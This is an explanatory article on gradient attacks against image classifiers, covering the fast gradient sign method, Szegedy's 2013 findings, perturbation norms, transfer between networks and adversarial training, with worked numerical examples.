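# Gradient attacks on image and speech models: the fast gradient sign method, its successors, and the robustness research they started

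## Image classifiers, gradients and the size of a perturbation

A gradient attack changes a machine-learning model's input very slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. For every pixel of a photograph, or every sample of a sound recording, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering the value would increase the model's error, then changes all the values together. A person can still recognise what is in the altered photograph, but the model's answer changes. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the added change a perturbation, written δ.

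Research on such attacks against neural networks grew quickly after 2013. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, they noted more than 3,000 papers on the subject. Most of those papers concern image classifiers, and to follow them a reader needs to know roughly how a classifier turns pixels into an answer, what a gradient is, and how researchers measure the size of a change to an image.

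### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The computer represents the picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 values in total, and programmers usually rescale each to between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class.

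Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and −1, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the classifier outputs the first class. Picking the largest probability is the only discontinuous step. The earlier steps are smooth, apart from kinks in some of them, so one can differentiate them. Both training and attacks depend on this.

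They differentiate the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier did on one image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.35 if the first class is correct and 1.35 if the second is.

The experiments often use three collections of labelled images. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey and 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, in colour and 32 pixels square. ImageNet is far larger. The part relevant here, from the annual competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual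 Recognition Challenge*, has 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs.

### Differentiating with respect to the input

Training adjusts the weights and leaves the pixels unchanged. For each batch of images, a program uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that one weight changed a little. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers. The program then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

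In an attack the weights stay as they are and the pixels move. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, write the two problems in matching form, with θ for the weights, x for the image and y for its correct label:

- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)
- attack: hold θ fixed and choose δ, from a set of small changes, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

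An attacker can use backpropagation, the same algorithm that trains the classifier, to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. These derivatives make up the input gradient. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, and a negative one means that darkening it does.

Logistic regression, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call perhaps the simplest possible model, is small enough to work through by hand. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier that must choose between classes A and B. It computes one logit,

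z = 10x₁ − 8x₂ − 1.5,

and gives class A the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For the image (0.60, 0.50) the logit is 6 − 4 − 1.5 = 0.5 and p is 0.62. The classifier answers A, and suppose that A is correct. The loss is −ln 0.62, or 0.47.

For this model, the derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel is −(1 − p) times that pixel's weight. That gives −3.78 for the first pixel and +3.02 for the second, so the attacker should darken the first and brighten the second. Moving each by 0.05 produces the image (0.55, 0.55). The logit falls to 5.5 − 4.4 − 1.5 = −0.4, p drops to 0.40, the loss rises to 0.91, and the model now classifies the image as B. A change of the same size in a different direction, brightening both pixels by 0.05, would have raised the logit to 0.6 and slightly increased the probability of A.

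The step just taken, which changes each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of its derivative's sign, is the fast gradient sign method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Based on the gradient, the loss should have risen by (3.78 + 3.02) × 0.05 = 0.34, but it rose by 0.44. The gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, and the slope changes as the image changes. The mismatch can be much worse in a deep network, so many later attacks take a series of small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

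Gradient attacks need inputs whose values can be changed by small amounts. A pixel at 0.60 can go to 0.59, and each of the thousands of measurements in a second of recorded sound can also be raised or lowered slightly. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) puts images and audio among the continuous domains, where an attacker can follow a gradient directly. Text is discrete, so there is no word one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog".

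### Norms and the budget

An attacker with complete freedom could paint a dog over the cat, and nobody would call the classifier's new answer a mistake. Experiments therefore cap the size of δ. The cap is the budget, written ε, and it means little until one says how to measure size. Researchers mostly use one of three norms. For a grey image of four pixels and the perturbation δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0), they work out as follows:

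- The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that change, here 2. (Mathematicians would object that it is not strictly a norm, but the name has stuck.)
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, here 0.04.

The choice of norm determines what kind of change the attacker can make. In a four-pixel image, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.04. An ℓ2 budget of 0.05 allows a change of 0.05 to one pixel or 0.025 to all four. An ℓ0 budget of 1 lets the attacker change only one pixel, but that pixel can go from black to white.

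The most common budget in the literature is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 converts these values to a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets every value in the picture change by up to eight levels at the same time. A red value of 100, for example, may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Croce and colleagues adopted this budget for CIFAR-10, along with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and set 4/255 for ImageNet.

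The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow perturbations of different sizes. Changing all 3,072 values by the full eight levels gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by little more than two levels. Accuracy figures under different norms are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

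### What people notice

Researchers cap δ to keep the picture looking the same to a person, but no norm measures whether it does. Carlini and Wagner (2016) said so in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, even though they used all three norms. Rotating a photograph by a degree or two is a standard counterexample. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people can hardly tell the difference, yet the norm of the change is large because nearly every pixel now holds its neighbour's value.

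Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether the ℓ∞ norm matches human perception. They recruited 68 participants online and kept the 42 who passed the attention checks. Each participant viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and strengthened a pattern of change until it was just noticeable. If the ℓ∞ norm matched perception, the threshold on a given photograph would be the same for every pattern. On the cat photograph, the median threshold was 35 levels when the change covered a patch of 8 by 12 pixels and 12 levels when it covered a square of 101 by 101.

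Another comparison in the same experiment is evidence against using any of these norms to measure how noticeable a change is. An equal change to 288 red values has the same size in every one of these norms, wherever the values lie. The median participant noticed the change at 62 levels when Sen and colleagues scattered it over the cat photograph, and at 37 when they placed it around the cat's eyes.

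In their data, participants noticed a fast-gradient-sign pattern on the panda at a median total change of about four levels per colour value, half of what 8/255 allows. Ordinary viewers cannot flip back to the original as the participants could, so the threshold in everyday conditions is probably higher. Still, "small" describes a perturbation of 8/255 on a photograph of that size better than the common term "invisible". *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) goes further and calls the 8/255 budget unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs pick out the altered CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, though an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool that too.

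Researchers still use these norms mostly because they make the problem exact enough to study. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) grant that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems right for an attacker who can do everything the norm-bounded one can and more, but it is less obvious for one who has to use printed stickers and cannot set individual pixels.

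### What the attacker knows and wants

The budget is one part of what security researchers call a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do, knows and wants to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights but may be able to send images to the model and see its outputs, which might be full probabilities or only the final label. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights.

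White-box access is a generous assumption for many deployed systems, and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. Researchers still assume white-box access when they test a defence. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key that the owner can easily replace. In addition, a model that withstands every attacker who has its weights also withstands those who lack them, but the reverse does not follow.

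An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand, so the attacker usually lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The difference matters most on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model confuse two similar breeds of dog.

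### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy, often called clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues count an image towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check all of these perturbations, and the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general.

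Researchers report the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. This figure is an upper bound on the share it would classify correctly under every perturbation within the budget, because the attack may have missed one that works. A weak or badly tuned attack therefore produces a high figure that means very little. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving for some images that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer, but this bound is often far too low.

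In the survey *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On a test set of 10,000 images, the attacks make the model misclassify roughly 1,800 that it otherwise classifies correctly. The best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Some of the gap in clean accuracy comes from comparing different network designs, but when Bunzel matched the robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were still 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

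## The 2013 discovery that barely visible changes fool image classifiers

Researchers were deliberately fooling simple classifiers almost ten years before anyone published an attack on a deep neural network. They began with spam filters, since spammers were already misspelling incriminating words and padding their messages with innocent ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the spammer's task as an optimisation problem. The filter adds up a score for each feature of a message, such as a word. Each alteration costs the spammer something, because a garbled advertisement sells less. The spammer therefore wants the cheapest set of alterations that gets the message through, called the minimum cost camouflage.

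Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter's parameters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed that the attacker can only send messages and see which ones the filter blocks. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, disguising a message took a median of 10 to 34 word changes, depending on the filter and the word list. Finding those changes took thousands of queries.

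These filters were linear, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) recall reading this and suspecting that the attack was better suited to linear classifiers. An attacker can use the gradient of a nonlinear classifier's score to find which features to change.

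In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) described an algorithm that changes a malicious file in small steps that lower the classifier's "malicious" score. Whenever the total change exceeds a set limit, the algorithm moves the file back to the edge of the permitted region. The PDF malware detectors they attacked counted keywords, which the attacker could add but not remove. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier. In a smaller demonstration on MNIST, the attack made such a classifier label a handwritten 3 as a 7, with a limit on the total change that averages about six grey levels per pixel.

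Neural networks resisted this attack better because their scores were nearly flat around many malicious files, so the algorithm had almost no gradient to follow. But the attack worked much better when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones.

### Szegedy's problem

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found the same phenomenon while working on a different question. By Biggio and Roli's account, he and his colleagues wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and expected that they would have to visibly change an object or its background to change a network's answer. Instead, almost invisible changes were enough. Szegedy said in the Scale AI interview *Christian Szegedy* that he found the first examples in 2011 and set them aside for almost two years.

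Gradient-based evasion was already known when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They showed that it worked on the best image classifiers of the time, with changes to ordinary photographs that people could hardly see. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. The paper also reported an unrelated finding about what individual units in a network represent.

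They posed the attack as a search for the smallest perturbation. Take an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and choose a wrong label t. Then

- minimise ‖δ‖₂, the Euclidean length of the perturbation,
- subject to the classifier giving x + δ the label t,
- and every pixel of x + δ staying between 0 and 1.

The attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the chosen label, with no fixed limit on its size. Biggio and colleagues had instead fixed a maximum size and pushed the detector's score as far as they could within it, because a small adjustment to the detector's threshold would catch a file that had only just evaded it. Biggio and Roli still think their approach is the better test of security, and that minimal perturbations are better suited to measuring a model's sensitivity.

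For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. The earlier two-pixel model computes z = 10x₁ − 8x₂ − 1.5 and puts the image (0.60, 0.50) in class A because z is 0.5. The shortest path to z = 0 runs along the gradient, has length 0.5/√(10² + 8²), or about 0.039, and ends at roughly (0.570, 0.524). Going any further in that direction changes the class. The earlier step of 0.05 on each pixel had a length of 0.071, nearly twice the minimum.

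### Penalty, optimiser and the search over c

A deep network has no such formula, and the condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label that changes in jumps has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty that changes smoothly:

minimise c·‖δ‖₂ + loss(θ, x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The second term is the network's loss for the target label. The constant c sets the weight of the perturbation's length relative to that loss.

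For a given c, they solved this with L-BFGS, an optimiser from the 1980s. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. L-BFGS also compares the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, and uses that estimate to choose better directions and step lengths. A full table of second derivatives would be more exact, but it can be enormous. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) used the same attack on a network with 146,523 inputs, for which the table would have more than 21 billion entries. L-BFGS stores only a few vectors. A variant of it also keeps every pixel within its permitted range.

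Nobody knows the right c beforehand. If it is too large, the optimiser leaves the image almost unchanged and the label stays correct. If it is too small, the attack succeeds with a larger perturbation than it needs. The search therefore goes as follows:

1. Pick a value of c and run L-BFGS on the pixels until it stops improving.
2. Check the network's label for the result.
3. If the label is t, keep the image and try a larger c. If it is not, try a smaller one.
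4. Once one value has succeeded and a larger one has failed, try the value halfway between them, and go on halving the gap until it is negligible.

Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the *smallest* c that works, which looks like a slip. In their formula c multiplies the perturbation's length, so the largest workable c gives the smallest perturbation. Tabacof and Valle multiply the loss term by the constant instead, so the smallest workable value is the right one. They start from a tiny constant, double it until the attack succeeds, and then bisect.

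L-BFGS may not find the smallest perturbation, because a deep network's loss is not convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and the search may stop at a local minimum. If the loss were convex, the method would find the exact minimum.

### Ostriches and digits

Szegedy and colleagues tried the attack on AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet labelled them as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, was 0.0065, which is less than two levels on the 0-to-255 scale. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows about five times as much distortion if every value changes by the full amount. The attack also worked on a car detector built on a network trained on unlabelled YouTube images.

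Fooling classifiers of MNIST digits took larger changes. Szegedy and colleagues brought several small classifiers to 0% accuracy on the images they altered, with a distortion of about 0.06, or 15 brightness levels. Changes of this size are easier to see, as Tabacof and Valle also noticed when they compared digits with photographs.

Random noise was far less effective. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion. The digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The direction of a perturbation evidently matters much more than its size, and a random direction is very unlikely to be harmful.

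### The same perturbations on other networks

An attack that depends on quirks of one network's training should fail on another network. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with six MNIST classifiers. Three were linear and differed in the strength of their weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. Two had two hidden layers, with 100 or 200 units per layer. The last was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The researchers made adversarial versions of training images for each classifier and tested them on all six.

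In the table, each row is a set of altered images, and each column gives the percentage that one classifier got wrong.

| Images altered to fool | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100–100 | 200–200 | Autoencoder | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
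| Linear, strong | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100–100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| 200–200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

The diagonal entries are 100 by construction. Some of the other figures overstate how well the altered images transfer, because the linear classifier with strong decay already gets 21.2% of the unaltered training images wrong. Most of the entries in its column therefore show little or no transfer. The column for the 100–100 network is easier to interpret because that network makes no errors on unaltered training images. It misclassifies 20.3% of the images altered to fool the 200–200 network, while noise 1.5 times as large causes no errors.

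Transfer is also very uneven. Images altered for the linear classifier with weak decay cause few errors in the 100–100 network, while those altered for the linear classifier with strong decay fool it almost half the time. The second set has more than twice the distortion of the first, which probably explains some of the difference but cannot explain all of it, because noise twice as large as the second set's distortion causes only 5% errors.

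All six classifiers had learned from the same images, so they might have picked up the same quirks. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the MNIST training set into halves of 30,000 and trained a 100–100 network on each. When they altered test images to fool the first network, the second got 5.9% of them wrong, against 2.4% with noise of about the same size. The effect was small, but when they scaled the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, against 2.7% with equally strong noise. A third network, with different layer sizes but trained on the same half of the data as the first, got 98% of the scaled-up examples wrong. Adversarial examples can thus transfer between networks that share no training data, though sharing it evidently helps a great deal.

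Biggio and Roli say the earlier PDF experiments were the first to demonstrate transfer. In those experiments, the attacker trained a substitute classifier on 100 files labelled by the target detector. Files that evaded the substitute evaded the detector almost as often as in a direct attack. The claim seems fair, though the substitute was the same type of classifier as the detector and was trained on its labels. Szegedy and colleagues showed transfer between models of different designs, without training one on the other's labels. Later attackers relied on transfer to fool models whose weights they could not see.

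### Bounds and pockets

To see how so small a change could alter the output so much, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how far each layer of AlexNet can stretch a perturbation. The largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. AlexNet's nonlinear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two points further apart. If L₁ to L₈ are the factors for the eight layers with weights, then

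‖change in output‖ ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L₈ × ‖δ‖.

The factors range from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and their product is about 790,000. This is an upper bound, which a perturbation could reach only if it was amplified as much as possible in every layer. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a high bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a low one would rule them out. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that the bound only weakly explains what happens near a particular image because it is a global property of the network.

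"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggests that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of the input space. The pockets would be so improbable that ordinary test images almost never fall in one, yet so numerous that one lies close to nearly every image. The paper compares them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line although a number picked at random is almost never rational. This would explain how a network can do well on a test set and still fail on slightly altered versions of nearly every image in it.

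The idea doesn't fit their own table well. The linear classifiers failed too, one of them at about the same distortion as the networks with hidden layers. A linear classifier has no pockets, because flat boundaries divide its input space into one unbroken region per class. Tabacof and Valle later found that the adversarial regions of deep networks are not tiny. They added random noise to adversarial images and had to make it considerably stronger than the original perturbation before the images reliably lost their wrong labels. By then Goodfellow and colleagues had offered the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

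Szegedy and colleagues also mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training data, continually replacing some with new ones made against the current network. The test error of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the images. All three error rates are for unaltered digits, so they show that the network generalised better but not whether it had become harder to attack.

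## The fast gradient sign method (2014)

Szegedy and colleagues' attack ran L-BFGS several times for each image, so training a network on fresh adversarial examples was hardly practical. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens, working with Szegedy at Google, published an attack that computes the input gradient only once per image. They developed it from their argument that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, an explanation that has held up less well than the attack.

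### Deriving the attack

Write g for the input gradient and n for the number of pixel values. For a small perturbation δ, calculus gives

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Goodfellow and colleagues put this approximation in place of the true loss and look for the δ that makes it largest, with no pixel changing by more than ε. The loss at the original image is fixed. The other terms do not affect one another, so the attacker can maximise each separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the budget allows, so

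δ = ε · sign(g),

and the approximate loss rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). One pass forward through the network and one pass back supply everything the attacker needs. A targeted version uses the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the perturbation.

FGSM uses the sign function because its budget is set in the ℓ∞ norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same reasoning gives δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which researchers call the fast gradient method. It changes each pixel in proportion to its derivative, whereas FGSM changes a pixel with a tiny derivative as much as any other.

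The approximation ignores curvature, so it underestimated the rise in the loss in the two-pixel example. For logistic regression, FGSM still finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. The loss depends on the image only through the logit z, and when A is the correct class, the loss always falls as z rises. The most damaging perturbation is therefore the one that lowers z the most. Because z is linear in the pixels, the budget allows it to fall by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), where the w's are the weights. In the example, the lowest possible value is 0.5 − 0.05 × (10 + 8) = −0.4, which is the value the FGSM step reached. For a deep network, FGSM isn't guaranteed to find the most damaging perturbation within the budget.

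### Many small changes in the same direction

A linear classifier of MNIST digits might have one weight for each of the 784 pixels, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1. If ε is 0.25, FGSM raises or lowers each pixel by 0.25, depending on the sign of its weight, so that every change pushes the score the same way. Each pixel shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and together they shift it by 784 × 0.025 = 19.6.

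If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.25 at random, with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.025 × √784 = 0.7. The two perturbations have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but a logit shift of 0.7 doubles the odds of a class, while a shift of 19.6 multiplies them by more than 300 million.

With n pixel values and weights of size m, the aligned change shifts the score by εmn and the random one by about εm√n, a ratio of about √n. This ratio is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and almost 400 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Weights of unequal size lower it, to about 0.8√n if they follow a bell curve. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures, because a faint pattern that lines up with the weights can affect the score more than much stronger patterns that do not.

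FGSM also reduces the accuracy of large networks much more than random noise does. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used 100 ImageNet photographs that five well-known networks all classified correctly. After an FGSM step with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness levels, the attacked network got 0 to 13% of them right, depending on the network. After random noise of the same strength, the five networks got 67 to 86% right.

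### What one step did to the classifiers of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues reported the following results. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions, and the softmax classifier has no hidden layer.

| Model | Test images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
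| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s.

These budgets are large. On MNIST, 0.25 is 64 of the 255 brightness levels, which anyone can see, and the root-mean-square change is about four times the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the MNIST budget by arguing that almost all the pixels are either ink or no ink, so a change of a quarter of the range should not matter, and people read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget is hard to compare with later ones because preprocessing had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

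In the paper's best-known example, FGSM changed how GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labeled a photograph of a panda, using an ε of 0.007. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, that is a single brightness level, an eighth of the 8/255 limit now usual for CIFAR-10. A classifier should not react to so small a change, because an 8-bit image file discards any finer detail.

A single step is much worse at producing a chosen wrong answer. When Liu and colleagues used the fast gradient method to aim at a particular label, the attacked ImageNet network gave that label for about 1% of the images, while an optimiser that took 100 steps almost always succeeded. They suggest that moving in one direction does not lead to many labels. They mapped two-dimensional slices of the space of images around one photograph, with the gradient as one axis, and found at most 21 of the 1,000 classes in each slice. Single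 steps also fail in targeted attacks on speech recognisers.

### Training on the attack

Because FGSM costs only one extra gradient, Goodfellow and colleagues could attack every training image at every step. They minimised the average of two losses,

½ · loss(θ, x, y) + ½ · loss(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y),

and recomputed the perturbation each time, so that the network always trained against an attack on its current weights.

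In logistic regression, the attack lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and adversarial training has to make up for that drop. The effect resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a similar sum to the training loss as a penalty. But weight decay keeps shrinking the weights however well the model does, while the adversarial term fades once the model classifies its examples by a wide margin. In maxout networks, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, whereas ℓ1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data.

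In 2014, adversarial training was partly meant to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. It lowered a maxout network's error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A wider network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% error over five runs with adversarial training, compared with 1.14% without it. Robustness improved far more, with the error rate under FGSM falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

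Training on noisy images did not have this effect. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on images with uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25. The networks' error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence. As in the calculation with 784 pixels, random noise hardly moves the score, so a network that learns to tolerate it learns almost nothing about the aligned change.

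The 17.9% figure comes from the same single-step attack that the network was trained on, and another result in the paper should have raised suspicion. Adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the trained one 19.6% of the time. An attacker who can see a network's weights should do at least as well as one who has to borrow examples from another model, but here the borrowed examples did slightly better. This suggests that training had partly made the network's gradient unreliable for finding inputs that fool it, an early sign of what researchers later called gradient masking.

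In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues measured how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary. They moved each MNIST digit in the direction of an adversarial example until the network's answer changed, which took an average distance of 1.64 for an undefended network. The distance differed by an average of 0.32 for a second undefended network and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. An attack with a Euclidean length of 5 went well past the boundary with or without adversarial training. Iterative attacks later completely defeated FGSM-trained networks.

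### Ensembles, generative models and RBF networks

Averaging several networks does not remove adversarial examples, which suggests that they don't come from the quirks of individual networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when FGSM targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

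They also tested whether a network would resist the attack if it learned what real digits look like, not only how to tell them apart. They used the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model trained to capture the distribution of the images. It misclassified only 0.88% of the clean MNIST test set, but its error rate rose to 97.5% under FGSM.

Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which are highly nonlinear, behaved differently. An RBF unit responds to images close to a stored template, and its response fades as images move away from that template in any direction. FGSM still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" because of this low confidence, but the term overstates their robustness, since the network got more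 than half its answers wrong. Low confidence helps only if someone acts on it, for instance by rejecting uncertain answers.

The same contrast appeared when Goodfellow and colleagues fed the models random noise instead of digits. A maxout network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of the noise images, and the RBF network did so for none. This fits the linear explanation, because a linear function's output becomes more extreme further from the training data. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and attempts to build deeper models from similar units failed because every model that resisted attack also had a high error rate on its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that designers had made networks nearly linear so that they would be easy to train, and that this also made them vulnerable to adversarial examples.

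### Broad regions and shared mistakes

If the loss is close to linear around an image, any perturbation that goes far enough in the direction of the gradient should fool the model, whatever else it changes. Adversarial examples would then fill broad regions rather than the scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed. To check this, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits. The curves were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε.

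Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many dimensions such a region has. Suppose a step straight along the gradient raises the loss by five times as much as the attacker needs. Then a step of the same length is still enough if a fifth of it lies along the gradient. At most 25 mutually perpendicular steps can meet this condition, because the squares of those fractions cannot add up to more than 1, and 25 × (1/5)² is exactly 1. With this construction they found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations that fooled a fully connected MNIST network, 25 of which also fooled a second, deeper one. Random combinations of the perturbations fooled the first network in 99% of attempts and the second in 89%. For two convolutional networks, the corresponding counts were 15 and 2.

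That method assumes that the loss is nearly linear. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) avoided this assumption in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and for ordinarily trained networks even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to notice. In random directions between these 50, the boundary was usually not much further away. These results are strong evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets.

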